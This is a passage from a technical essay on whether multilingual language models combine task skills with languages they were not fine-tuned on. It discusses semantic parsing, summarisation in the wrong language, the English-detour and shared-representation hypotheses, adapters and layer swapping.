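verb phrase → ⟨verb + object, object + verb⟩

The resulting dataset, MCWQ-R, covers Japanese and Chinese. In a manual check of 42 questions for each language, all the rule-based translations were acceptable, compared with 71.4% of Google's.

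Even with better translations, mT5 still got fewer than 2% of queries right in either language. On the new structures, 71% of its wrong answers to Chinese questions added a condition that someone must come from China, and 76% of its wrong answers to Japanese questions added the same condition for Japan. The model had detected the language of the question but treated it as part of the question's meaning.

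A second model did much better. It combined the frozen multilingual model mBART50 with new layers trained on the English questions. Wang and Hershcovich also trained versions in Japanese and Chinese as an upper bound.

| Split | English | Japanese, trained in English | Japanese, trained in Japanese | Chinese, trained in English | Chinese, trained in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 98.9 | 58.0 | 98.7 | 58.2 | 98.8 |
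| New structures | 55.2 | 35.4 | 58.3 | 37.7 | 59.9 |

Translation quality affected the results. With Google's translations, the English-trained model had scored only 34.4% in Japanese and 43.7% in Chinese on the random split. The choice of model mattered even more, which is a reason for caution about the merging experiments, which also used mT5. However, the fine-tuned versions of mT5 described earlier transferred well on tasks such as inference, so mT5's weakness here may be specific to writing database queries.

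The table also gives a better answer to the question that MCWQ left open. On the random split, the English-trained model reached 59% of the ceiling in both languages. On new structures, it reached 61% in Japanese and 63% in Chinese. Changing the language therefore lowered the score by about the same proportion whether the structures were familiar or new. In terms of the earlier formula, task difficulty and language do not seem to interact when their effects are measured as proportions. These figures are averages, and Wang and Hershcovich found that the gap between the English-trained model and the ceiling was generally smaller for simple questions than for complex ones.

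Even an accurate translation can merge structures that are distinct in English. English has both "the film's parent" and "a parent of the film", but the Japanese and Chinese translations use one pattern for both. As a result, 58 Japanese and 37 Chinese questions appeared in both the training and test sets, although the English splits allow no such overlap. A combination that is new in the English test may already appear in another language's training data, which makes scores on translated tests of composition hard to compare across languages.

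mT5 and mBART50 both date from 2020, so these scores say little about what current models can do with the same questions. More recent work suggests that even the difficulty with new structures in a single language depends heavily on the training data. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) reports that adding a wider variety of constructions to the training data raised accuracy on new sentence structures in COGS, an English test, from about 2% to over 90%. If English questions with more varied structures had the same effect on MCWQ-R, scores in Japanese and Chinese might rise too, without any change in how well the model connects the languages.

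## Understanding a language and writing in it

*Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization* illustrates why new languages might be harder than new image styles with the example of a model trained on English text that has to write Arabic. But only four of the paper's 15 held-out pairs, the summarisation pairs, require the model to write text, and only one of those is in Arabic.

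### Which language should a summary be in?

A model that has learned natural language inference in English can use the same labels for sentences in Thai. The label "contradiction" means the same thing for both languages, so the model can safely ignore which language the input is in. But a summary has to be written in a particular language, so the model has to select both the content and the language at every token.

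English training examples don't determine that second choice. The articles and summaries are all in English, so they fit both the rule "write in the language of the article" and the rule "write in English". The two rules give different results only when the article is in another language. The merging grid has the same ambiguity, because the copy of mT5 that learned to summarise was trained only on Thai articles with Thai summaries and could have learned to summarise everything in Thai.

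### Summaries that slip into English

*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation* (Vu, Barua and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned mT5 on English summaries and tested it in 17 other languages. The articles are how-to guides from WikiLingua, which the merging experiments also used. One score measures how much a summary overlaps with a human-written one. The other is a language detector's average confidence, from 0 to 100, that the text is in the right language.

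They compared two kinds of training. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, while prompt tuning freezes the model and learns only 100 artificial tokens placed before each input. The table shows results for the largest mT5, with 13 billion parameters, after training in English. One of the tests in the table is question answering, in which the model copies its answer from a passage.

| Test | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning |
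|---|---|---|
| Questions in Russian (F1) | 85.0 | 80.3 |
| Questions in Thai (F1) | 75.8 | 71.6 |
| Summaries in Russian (overlap) | 27.2 | 29.2 |
| Summaries in Thai (overlap) | 30.1 | 37.4 |
| Confidence that Russian summaries are in Russian | 57.5 | 84.4 |
| Confidence that Thai summaries are in Thai | 16.8 | 75.5 |

Full fine-tuning gave better answers to questions in both languages but worse summaries. The fully tuned model could evidently read Thai and apply a skill it had learned in English, but it often didn't write in Thai. The problem was worse in smaller models. At 3.7 billion parameters, the size used in the merging experiments, confidence fell to 19.3 for Russian, though it was 24.9 for Thai.

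The 300-million-parameter model's summaries had an overlap score of 14.6, but the detector's confidence that they were in Russian was 0.0. Copying the first 64 tokens of each Russian article scored 16.5. A score of about 15 could therefore come from a summary in the wrong language or from Russian text that doesn't summarise anything.

Two of the researchers, native speakers of Vietnamese and Hindi, read 50 summaries from each method. The fully tuned model often switched languages within a sentence, as in "Go to a डेंटिस्ट", where the last word is Hindi for "dentist". A bilingual reader could usually understand these mixtures, and they were reasonable summaries. In Vietnamese, full fine-tuning scored 34.0 and prompt tuning 38.0, but the reader judged the summaries to be similar in quality after mentally translating the English words into Vietnamese. Most of the difference in scores therefore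 seems to reflect the output language and not the skill of summarising.

### What kept the model in the right language

Vu and colleagues call the problem catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during later training. As one remedy, they made 1% of the training examples gap-filling exercises on unlabelled text in the target language. The next table shows the effect on the fully tuned 13-billion-parameter model. It also includes results from models trained on summaries in the target language, which serve as a ceiling.

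| Training | Russian overlap | Russian confidence | Thai overlap | Thai confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English summaries | 27.2 | 57.5 | 30.1 | 16.8 |
| English summaries and 1% unlabelled text | 32.3 | 78.7 | 32.4 | 32.4 |
| Summaries in the target language | 36.6 | 95.5 | 48.8 | 99.9 |

The unlabelled text closed more than half the gap in Russian but only about an eighth in Thai. Shortening the learned prompt worked better for Thai. With ten artificial tokens instead of 100, confidence rose from 75.5 to 91.3 and overlap from 37.4 to 41.2. A 100-token prompt trained on Thai summaries had an overlap of 45.0. With a single token, the model wrote almost entirely in Thai, but overlap fell to 36.4. Its English score also fell, so it had probably learned less about summarising.

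Training on a different set of English summaries beforehand made the results much worse. The fully tuned model's confidence score for French dropped from 86.0 to 9.9. Prompts with separate task and language parts helped smaller models choose the right language but didn't always improve the summaries.

### Can languages become too similar inside a model?

Li and Murray offer an explanation of why training that helps with labels can hurt writing. They fine-tuned a smaller mT5 on one language and found that its representations of sentences and their translations became more similar during training. If an English sentence and its French translation have identical representations, a model that has learned to label the first will give the second the same label. But those representations give the part of the model that writes summaries no information about which language to use.

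To describe how tasks differ, they define label overlap as the share of translated examples that have the same correct output in both languages:

d = number of examples with the same output / number of examples

The value d measures how much of the written answer stays the same after translation. If 90 out of 100 translated questions keep the same written answer, d is 90%. For judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, d is 100%, because translation doesn't change the answer. For WikiLingua summaries, d is about 0.13%, and the overlap is mostly names and numbers. Greater similarity between representations across languages correlated strongly with better transfer in part-of-speech tagging and paraphrase detection (rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.91), but weakly with worse transfer in three writing tasks (−0.33 to −0.39).

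The proposed remedy was to train on two source languages without increasing the total number of examples. A model trained to write titles in German mostly wrote German titles for French stories, with a detector confidence of 67.7 for German and 20.5 for French. When the training examples came from both German and Chinese, confidence in French rose to 88.2. This result fits the explanation, since adding a second language also kept the representations from becoming too similar. But it fits the two rules equally well, because examples in two languages show the model that the title should be in the same language as the story.

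Li and Murray also tried choosing the saved version of the model with the most distinct representations, without adding a language. This version scored 26.5 on Chinese summaries, compared with 22.4 for the version that did best in English. But representations become more similar during training, so the method may just favour earlier versions, which have had less time to learn to write only in English.

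The French titles also show that an overlap score can be a poor measure of whether text is in the right language. Adding Chinese more than quadrupled the detector's confidence in French but raised the overlap score only from 23.9 to 24.9. Adding English instead of Chinese raised confidence to 76.2 but lowered the overlap score to 22.3.

### Wrong-language answers in newer models

Models newer than mT5 rarely make this mistake so completely. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to translate English sentences into languages such as Arabic and Thai. They used only sentences whose reference translations contain no Latin letters, so any Latin letter in the output counts as an error. The table gives the percentage of responses with at least one character from the wrong script.

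| Model | Chinese or Japanese characters | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.27 | 5.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.5 | 12.1 |

Most of these errors are stray words in otherwise correct answers. The test can't detect a Spanish word in an English sentence, since both use Latin letters, and it names the language to use, which makes the choice easy. Even so, the leading models' error rates are far too low to explain a large transfer gap.

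The smaller models usually had the right word available. At points where Qwen3 8B might switch script, a token in the right language was among its three most likely choices 99.3% of the time. Adding a small network that blocks tokens from unsuitable scripts cut the model's Latin-letter errors from 12.1% to 2.0%. The translation score stayed at 12.1, so the errors had hardly affected the score.

In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested six models with up to four billion parameters. They put four worked examples in one language in the prompt and asked for an answer in another. The models answered in the wrong language more often when the target language had a non-Latin script. These errors were not consistently related to how well the models transferred tasks, and the researchers treat answering in the wrong language as a separate problem. This is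 partly to be expected, because their transfer tests ask for labels, options or numbers, which a model can give without writing in the target language.

Very small models can still fail in particular languages. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters had a language pass rate of 94.3 in Russian but 2.0 in Hindi. The same model scored only 45.3 in English, so the measure may also reflect other faults.

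A model can also choose the right language and still write it badly. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tests translation through sequences of languages. Gemini 3 Flash averaged a quality score of 91.0 for languages with plenty of text and 75.4 for African and South American languages with little text. The next-best model on the second group scored 43.7.

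### Captions in languages that had none

Spravil, Houben and Behnke (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Conditional Emergence of Multilingual Image Captioning*, tested held-out pairs in a task that requires writing. They trained models to describe images and to translate English sentences, but provided captions in only two of the six languages:

| Task | English | German | French | Spanish | Russian | Chinese |
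|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning | **training** | **training** | held-out | held-out | held-out | held-out |
| Translation from English | – | **training** | **training** | **training** | **training** | **training** |

This directly tests composition as defined here, because training covers both captioning and Spanish but never Spanish captions. The seven training pairs also connect all eight tasks and languages in a single graph, in which German links the two tasks, whereas the merging grid has no such link.

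The test is easier than it appears from the grid, because each translation example comes with an image that a program matched to the sentence. The models could therefore learn some connections between pictures and Spanish words directly, even without Spanish captions.

The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 0.4 to 11.2 billion parameters, on between 0.5 and 10 million examples. They then measured the loss on Spanish and Chinese captions, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. A scaling law is a formula that predicts such a result from quantities like model size. Theirs is approximately

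loss = 12.47 × P^(−0.07) × S^(−0.04) × T^0.44

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of training examples and T is the loss in Spanish and Chinese before this training. T is lower for a model that already knows the languages. The exponents show how much each change should help, and the researchers fitted a similar formula for captions in English and German:

| Change | Loss on held-out captions | Loss on English and German captions |
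|---|---|---|
| Ten times the parameters | 15% lower | 22% lower |
| Ten times the examples | 9% lower | 29% lower |
| Half the starting loss | 26% lower | 6% lower |

Knowing a language beforehand seems to matter much more when a model has no captions in that language. But the formula is based on only 16 training runs, and T has only two values, one for the two smaller models and one for the two larger models, which use a different language model (Gemma 2). The effect of prior language knowledge is therefore hard to separate from other differences between the two designs.

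### The same low score for two different failures

Although the loss fell, the models still wrote captions in English or German when asked for one of the other four languages. This can happen because researchers normally calculate the loss by giving the model the correct caption up to each token. After the first word or two, that text shows which language to continue in. When the model writes its own caption, it has to produce those first words in the right language itself.

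Spravil and colleagues then supplied the first few words, such as "La photo montre" ("The photo shows") in French. The scores below measure similarity to human-written captions, averaged over the four held-out languages. The last column shows the same models' scores after fine-tuning that included captions in all six languages.

| Parameters | No opening words | With opening words | After fine-tuning |
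|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 0.8 | 1.7 | 40.0 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 5.6 | 44.7 |
| 3.5 billion | 0.8 | 24.1 | 43.7 |
| 11.2 billion | 0.9 | 26.6 | 46.3 |

Without the opening words, all four models appear to have failed equally. With them, the largest model reached 57% of its fine-tuned score and the smallest only 4%. The largest model could caption in the new languages but didn't start writing in them unprompted, while the smallest could barely caption in them even with the opening words.

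For English and German, which had captions in training, the largest model with opening words reached about 50% and 51% of its fine-tuned scores. By this rough comparison, the held-out languages did as well as the trained ones. The opening words probably helped with style too, since they raised the English score from 24.3 to 39.3. The sharp improvement between 1 and 3.5 billion parameters coincides with the change to Gemma 2, so size alone may not explain it.

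### How to divide a low score

If an answer in the wrong language scores zero, then

score = share of answers in the right language × average score of those answers

Suppose two models each get 20% of Thai questions right, and a model trained on Thai questions gets 80%. The first model answers in Thai only a quarter of the time, but 80% of those answers are right, so its problem is with output language. The second always answers in Thai, so it has either failed to transfer the skill or writes Thai too poorly to express the answer.

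This calculation can mislead if a model tends to use Thai for the easier questions. It is better to score every question again with the output language fixed, by supplying the opening words in that language or blocking other scripts. Researchers can also ask bilingual readers to judge the content in whatever language the model used. If a model summarises a Thai article well in English, it has combined summarising with reading Thai, even though it has failed the task as set. Testing translation into Thai also helps, because a model that translates well but summarises badly probably doesn't have a general problem with writing Thai.

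The score for output language also depends on how it is measured. *TLPO* (2026) defines one pass rate as the share of words in the right script and another as the share of responses with no wrong words. If five out of ten 50-word answers each contain one wrong word, the first rate is 99% and the second is 50%. Neither rate measures the quality of the answers. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) therefore scores the language of summaries separately from their quality, and checks language by token, line and whole response.

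Without this separation, an improvement can be misleading too. In *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), fine-tuning on English data unexpectedly improved a model's scores on a multilingual task of rewriting harmful text. Before fine-tuning, the model had often translated the text into English without being asked, which lowered its scores. Some of the apparent gain in rewriting skill may therefore have come from staying in the text's original language.

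A model can also give an answer in the wrong form, such as a sentence where the test expects "yes" or "no". For tasks with fixed answers, researchers can take the permitted answer to which the model gives the highest probability. Philippy and colleagues make the form clear by starting the model's answer with words like "The relationship is:" for natural language inference.

In the merging experiments, eight of the held-out pairs have a fixed choice of answers, and low scores on these may partly reflect invalid answers. Comparing permitted answers would suit these pairs. The four summarisation pairs would need separate scores for language and content, including a check for summaries in Thai. For the three question-answering pairs, it would be enough to check first whether the model copied a phrase from the passage, and then whether it was the right phrase.

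## Does success show that the model combined two skills?

Suppose a model fine-tuned on English questions and Thai summaries answers Thai questions correctly and in good Thai. According to premise 1, it must have combined its question-answering skill with its ability to use Thai. But it may have already learned to answer Thai questions in pretraining. It may also convert the Thai text into something close to English before applying the English skill, or represent the two languages so similarly that the skill works in both. The first explanation would be an alternative to composition. The other two look more like descriptions of how composition happens, although they change what we can infer from a success.

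### Practice during pretraining

Developers usually present RoBERTa and T5 as English models, yet both do surprisingly well in other languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, traced part of this ability to the training data. They ran a language classifier over six collections of supposedly English text and read a sample of the lines it marked as non-English. Other languages made up 0.78% of RoBERTa's data and 0.22% of T5's, but one collection still contained about 406 million non-English tokens.

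After fine-tuning to tag parts of speech in languages other than English, RoBERTa did better in those that had more text in its pretraining data (a rank correlation of 0.51). Its performance correlated less strongly with a language's grammatical distance from English (−0.29). Blevins and Zettlemoyer conclude that models like RoBERTa are not performing zero-shot transfer.

Their finding is evidence against the idea that a model can use a skill in a language absent from its training data, but not against composition. A model learns some French from a stray French news article, but not how to label French nouns. Knowledge of the language is one of the two parts a model needs under premise 1, so such text supplies that part but not the combination.

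The only serious alternative to composition as an explanation is that pretraining included the task in that language, as with the Thai pages of questions and answers mentioned at the start. This is more likely for some tasks than for others. Many news sites put a short summary above each article, but hardly anyone writes a web page that labels pairs of sentences as "entailment" or "contradiction". Success at inference in Thai is therefore probably better evidence of composition than success at summarising, unless the pretraining data included a copy of a published test.

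This exposure could make a pass much weaker evidence of composition. In the earlier example, a pass multiplied the odds that a model composes by 90, because only one in a hundred models that don't compose would pass. If practice in pretraining lets three in ten of those models pass, a pass multiplies the odds by only three.

### Removing the pages that mix languages

Web pages that contain two languages may also help, because they can show a model directly which words and sentences correspond. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of these pages in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* by pretraining twelve models from scratch. Each had 1.35 billion parameters and learned English together with French, German or Spanish. For each pair of languages, one model trained on ordinary web text and another on the same text without the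 mixed pages, which made up about 2% of it. A third trained on the filtered text with the translations restored, and a fourth on the filtered text with only the pages that switch between languages without translating restored.

Removing the mixed pages lowered the average score on a standard measure of translation quality from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the translations raised it to 20.2, while restoring only the pages that switch languages raised it to 12.4. Models trained without mixed pages often kept the gist of a sentence but lost the details. One of them translated "He's a hero to his kids and his wife" into German as "a hero to his family and his wife".

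Other abilities depended on these pages much less. Scores fell by about 10% on questions in one language about a passage in another, and changed by at most 4% on tests of understanding and reasoning, including natural language inference. So the models didn't need to see two languages side by side to understand both, as we would expect if a model can learn a skill and a language from separate documents and use them together.

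The experiment doesn't rule out the main rival explanation, though, because French pages with questions and answers stayed in the data. The models also saw five worked examples in each prompt, so these were not strict tests of held-out pairs. French, German and Spanish share an alphabet and many tokens with English, which could have connected the languages without any mixed pages. A stricter test would remove one task in one language from pretraining and keep everything else. The agreement experiment described earlier did something similar for a single grammatical rule and found only small gains from one language to another.

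### A detour through English

The earlier finding about romanised Hindi relied on the logit lens, a method that shows which token a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Llama-2, whose pretraining text was almost 90% English. The researchers gave the model a few French, German or Russian words with their Chinese translations, then one more word to translate.

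In the 80-layer version, the first 40 layers did not favour any particular word. The next 30 favoured the correct word in English, although the task did not require English, and only the last ten favoured the Chinese word. The pattern was similar when the prompt was entirely in Chinese and the model had to fill a gap in a sentence.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, looked at whole sentences instead of single words. When Gemma 2 wrote Mandarin, the English equivalents of 71% of its words appeared in earlier layers. The figure was 69% for Mixtral, 55% for Llama 3.1 and 41% for Aya, which had the most multilingual training of the four. Nouns and verbs usually appeared in English first, but words such as "the" and "of" rarely did in Llama and Aya. These two models may therefore determine much of the content in an English-like form and most of the grammar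 in the language they are writing.

They also changed the models' activity directly. If h is the list of numbers that represents a model's activity at one layer, they replaced it with

h + γv

where v represents a topic, such as animals, and γ sets the strength of the change. To find v, they compared the model's activity on sentences about the topic with its activity on other sentences. Values of v that came from English sentences were the most effective at getting the model to mention the topic, even when it was writing in another language.

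Does such a detour compete with composition? If the model answers a Thai question by way of English, the process is roughly

answer = write_Thai(skill(read_Thai(question)))

where read_Thai converts the question into an English-like form and write_Thai converts the answer back. The model learned the middle step from English questions and the outer two from Thai text. All three are necessary, so the detour is a way of combining the skill with the language.

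A model that translates the Thai internally still passes the test, because the test measures what the model can do as a whole. A student who runs a Thai exam paper through a translation program gets no credit for the Thai, but the model does the translation itself.

A detour through English would change what a failure means. If a model learns to summarise in Thai and then summarises badly in Korean, the cause may be a weak connection between Korean and English, even though English appears in neither the training pair nor the test. In the merging grid, 11 of the 15 held-out pairs are in languages other than English, and for eight of those the training pair isn't in English either. It isn't clear that mT5 takes such a detour, since its developers gave languages with little text a larger share of its training.

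Wendler and colleagues are also cautious about saying that Llama-2 works in English. Most of the activity in the middle layers doesn't directly affect the next token, so the logit lens can't show what that activity represents. They suggest that the model works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages.

### One representation for several languages

If a model works with concepts shared across languages, there may be little to combine. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models map different languages, code and pictures into one shared space, where inputs with similar meanings lie close together. The team tested this with 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations. In the middle layers of all four models they examined, a sentence was more similar to its translation than to an unrelated sentence in the other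 language.

The shared space tends to resemble whichever language dominated pretraining. In Baichuan-2, which learned mainly from Chinese, English text passed through a stage closer to Chinese words. BLOOM, trained on a more balanced mixture of languages, showed no clear internal language but still represented translations similarly. A model can therefore share representations across languages without an English-like stage.

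Wu and colleagues also subtracted Llama-3's activity for "Bad" from its activity for "Good" and added the result while the model was continuing Spanish or Chinese text. This made the text more positive, or more negative when they reversed the change. The English words worked about as well as their Spanish or Chinese equivalents, whereas Schut and colleagues got better results from English. The two experiments tried to change different things, but in both, a change derived from English had the intended effect in other languages.

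Similar representations don't show that the model keeps meaning and language apart. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested for this separation with two translation prompts. The first asked Llama-2 to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the second to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. The researchers copied the activity at the end of the first prompt into the same place in the second, one layer at a time.

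Copying one of the first dozen or so layers didn't change the model's output, the Chinese for "lemon". Copying a layer between about 12 and 16 produced the Italian for "lemon", which changed the language but not the concept. Copying a later layer produced the Italian for "book". Copying activity from the word being translated, instead of from the end of the prompt, could also produce the Chinese for "book".

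Two explanations fit these results. The model might store the concept and the language separately, or it might store a German "book" and a French "book" as different things and translate between particular pairs of languages. If they are separate, the activity for concept C in language ℓ could be a sum:

z(C, ℓ) = z_C + z_ℓ

Averaging over k languages then gives

z_C + (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_k) / k

which leaves the concept intact and blends only the languages. If concept and language are entangled, the average might not correspond to any usable concept. Dumas and colleagues averaged the activity for a word over prompts with five different input languages and put the result into a French-to-Chinese prompt. The correct Chinese word became more likely than when they used a single prompt, and the same happened in the other models they tried. They studied only simple words, such as "book", and suggest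 that a concept tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit" (a feeling of solitude in the woods), may behave differently.

### What would be left to combine?

If a Thai question and its English translation had exactly the same representation in the model's middle layers, fine-tuning on English questions would also improve the model's answers to Thai ones. The model would not have to do anything new when it first received a Thai question, because pretraining would already have taught it to represent Thai in the form it shares with English.

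Something similar may be true of Anna, the chess player from earlier. If she thinks about chess in positions and plans rather than in English sentences, she only has to put a thought into words to explain a move in German. She uses both her chess and her German, but doesn't need a further ability to combine them.

Premise 1 could mean that a model needs just the two parts, or that it also needs a separate ability to combine them. A model with a shared representation can have both parts without needing that separate ability. On the first reading, success on a held-out pair shows that a skill is available in another language, but not that the model would be good at combining other things, such as a new sentence structure with a familiar one.

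Models share representations across languages only in part. If everything were shared, a model that could read Tamil well enough for one task should be able to use that ability in others. But the large LoRA model described earlier lost half its score when its training left out semantic parsing in Tamil, and almost nothing when it left out question answering. A shared representation of the meaning also isn't enough to write a summary, because the model has to keep track of the output language. The experiments with "book" and "lemon" suggest that it can store the output language separately from the meaning, at least for single words.

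### Exchangeable adapters

Researchers have also tried to separate task and language by design. In 2020, Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues, in *MAD-X*, put them into different add-on parts called adapters. An adapter is a small pair of layers inserted into a pretrained model whose own parameters stay fixed. A language adapter computes

output = U · ReLU(D · h) + r

where h is the model's activity at that point. D reduces its 768 numbers to 384, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and U expands the result back to 768. Adding r, the activity from just before, means that the adapter only has to learn a correction.

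To find names in Quechua, a language of the Andes, they first trained one language adapter on unlabelled English text and another on unlabelled Quechua text. They then placed a task adapter on top of the English adapter and trained only the task adapter, on labelled English examples. For the test, they replaced the English adapter with the Quechua one and kept the task adapter. They also swapped a second pair of adapters, which adjusted the model's token embeddings to each language.

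This method averaged 38.2 F1 at finding names across 16 source and 16 target languages, compared with 32.6 for ordinary fine-tuning of the same model and 29.8 with only the task adapter. The gains were largest when the skill moved from a language with plenty of pretraining text to one with little or none. The same language adapters worked for question answering and for reasoning about cause and effect, though on question answering the method was no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

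It is tempting to conclude that one adapter contains the language and the other the task. If so, using the wrong language adapter should do serious damage. Kunz and Holmström (2024), in *The Impact of Language Adapters in Cross-Lingual Transfer for NLU*, tried this with two multilingual models on inference, paraphrase detection and reasoning about cause and effect. The table gives the average accuracy:

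| Language adapter used in the test | XLM-R | Multilingual BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Target language | 72.6 | 62.7 |
| Source language, kept from training | 70.2 | 64.8 |
| None, after training with one | 71.0 | 59.8 |
| None in training or testing | 72.6 | 64.9 |

Models that never had a language adapter did as well as any others. With multilingual BERT, keeping the source-language adapter worked better on average than switching to the target-language one. The effect of switching also varied widely between languages. When the models had learned inference in English, switching to the Swahili adapter raised XLM-R's accuracy in Swahili from 59.0% to 65.2%, while switching to the Arabic adapter lowered multilingual BERT's accuracy in Arabic from 62.7% to 38.7%.

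These results are easier to reconcile with the earlier ones if the language adapter holds only what the pretrained model lacks. XLM-R had already learned a good deal of German in pretraining, so a German adapter could add little. A Quechua adapter could add much more because Quechua was missing from the pretraining data. We therefore can't infer from a module's label where the model stores the language, or from a successful exchange of modules that each contains a complete skill.

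### Exchanging whole layers

In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) looked for the separation in an ordinary model instead of building it in. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 on English maths problems and another on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese, with no maths. Maths in Swahili, for example, was therefore a held-out pair.

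Language training mostly changed the layers nearest the input and output of the 32-layer model, while maths training mostly changed the second half. The copy trained on maths kept its improvement in maths when the researchers restored its first five and last two layers to their original values. They then filled those positions with layers from the copy trained on language, averaging the two copies where the sections met.

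The next table gives average accuracy on school maths problems in each language. The results use the default choice of layers rather than the best choice for each test. "Both averaged" is ordinary model merging, with the better of two weightings.

| Language | Original model | Language copy | Maths copy | Both averaged | Layers swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 |
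| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 38.5 |

The layer-swapped model scored higher than both copies in Swahili and Telugu, but lower than the maths copy in Bengali and Japanese. English maths training had already raised scores in all four languages by 4.7 to 9.1 points. Most of the success in Swahili therefore came without any added Swahili training, presumably because the original model could already process some Swahili.

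The additive formula from earlier gives another way to judge the combination. In Telugu, language training added 8.0 points and maths training added 8.1, so the formula predicts a score of 28.1. The swapped model reached 22.7. It also fell short of the predicted score in Bengali and Japanese, and exceeded it only in Swahili, by three points. Some of the shortfall may come from the layers that the swap discards.

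For Swahili, models trained on the maths and language data together averaged 32.1%, almost the same as the swapped models. The best swapped model scored 37.2% and the best jointly trained one 32.8%, but each figure is the best of many attempts, so the averages are a safer comparison.

The swap's success suggests that fine-tuning changes for language and for maths are partly separate in this model. It is weaker evidence that the underlying abilities are separate. Both copies started from the same pretrained model and trained only briefly, so most of what they had learned about Swahili and arithmetic was the same in every swapped layer. Bandarkar and colleagues leave open whether the method would work with a model whose pretraining was less dominated by English.

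### Between an English adapter and a Bengali one

*Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* compares what a model learns when it practises the same task in two languages. Its researchers trained one LoRA adapter, the kind of cheap parameter update described earlier, on English examples and another on translations of them. Both started from the same model. They then mixed the two adapters in different proportions and tested each mixture in the target language:

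θ_α = (1 − α) θ_English + α θ_target

With α = 0, this is the English adapter, and with α = 1, the target-language one. If performance holds up all the way along this line, the two adapters have linear mode connectivity. The paper also requires the English adapter to score about as well as the target-language one. To measure how far performance falls short in between, it uses the barrier

B = max over α of [(1 − α) M(θ_English) + α M(θ_target) − M(θ_α)]

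where M is the score in the target language. Suppose that the English adapter scores 0.46 on Bengali maths and the Bengali adapter 0.50 (invented numbers). Halfway between them, a straight line would give 0.48. If the mixture scores only 0.38, and no other mixture falls further below the line, the barrier is 0.10.

Almost all the pairs of adapters for natural language inference and question answering were connected, but most of the pairs for maths were not. However, the maths comparison covers only four of the 27 combinations of model and language. In the other 23, fine-tuning on maths in the target language made the model worse, so there was no good target-language adapter to compare with.

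To find the layers responsible, the researchers next divided each model into thirds and continued training one third of the English adapter on 500 maths problems in the target language. Training either the early or the middle layers connected most of the pairs, while training the final layers helped less. This suggests that the English adapter was weaker at reading the problem or working with its meaning than at writing the answer.

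They then tried a version without any target-language data, giving the middle layers 500 more maths problems in English. On average, the barrier fell from 0.102 to 0.084 and accuracy rose from 0.468 to 0.478. The paper treats this as evidence that the middle layers do work that is common to all languages. With only four cases, it is worth looking at each one:

| Model and language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Barrier before | Barrier after |
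|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Bengali | 0.460 | 0.456 | 0.110 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3 8B, Bengali | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.062 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3 8B, Swahili | 0.228 | 0.216 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Qwen3 8B, Thai | 0.696 | 0.668 | 0.074 | 0.036 |

Accuracy improved in only one of the four combinations. Qwen3 answered 21 more of the 250 test questions correctly in Bengali, while the other three combinations answered 11 fewer in total, and their average accuracy fell from 0.461 to 0.447. None of the variants trains the early or final layers on the same extra English problems, so we also can't tell whether the choice of middle layers mattered.

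In a smaller Qwen3 model tested in eight languages, training the middle layers gave a similarly small gain in accuracy, from 0.367 to 0.379. Training its early layers on plain text in the target language halved the barrier, from 0.029 to 0.014, but lowered accuracy to 0.276. The barrier compares mixtures of the two adapters with the adapters themselves, so it can shrink while one adapter gets worse.

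Connectivity also doesn't show what the two adapters have learned. If the English and Thai adapters for natural language inference both relied on negation to spot contradictions, a mixture of them would probably work just as well, and the pair would count as connected.

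## How hard the test is for current models

On school mathematics, the best current models do almost as well in other languages as in English. But they lose accuracy when recalling a fact that appears mainly in another language, and they do badly in languages with almost no text online. The benchmarks for mathematics and recall don't keep any task-language pair out of training, so they show how hard a change of language is in everyday use but give only weak evidence about composition.

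### Have models got better at transfer?

Bajpai and colleagues tested twenty models, counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately, on three benchmarks. MGSMv2 has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. MMLU-ProX-Lite has 588 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects in 29 languages, and ECLeKTic has factual questions in 12 languages.

On all three, target accuracy rises almost linearly with source accuracy (R² above 0.94). To find out whether transfer itself has improved, the researchers looked for newer models that do better in the target languages than a line fitted to the older models predicts.

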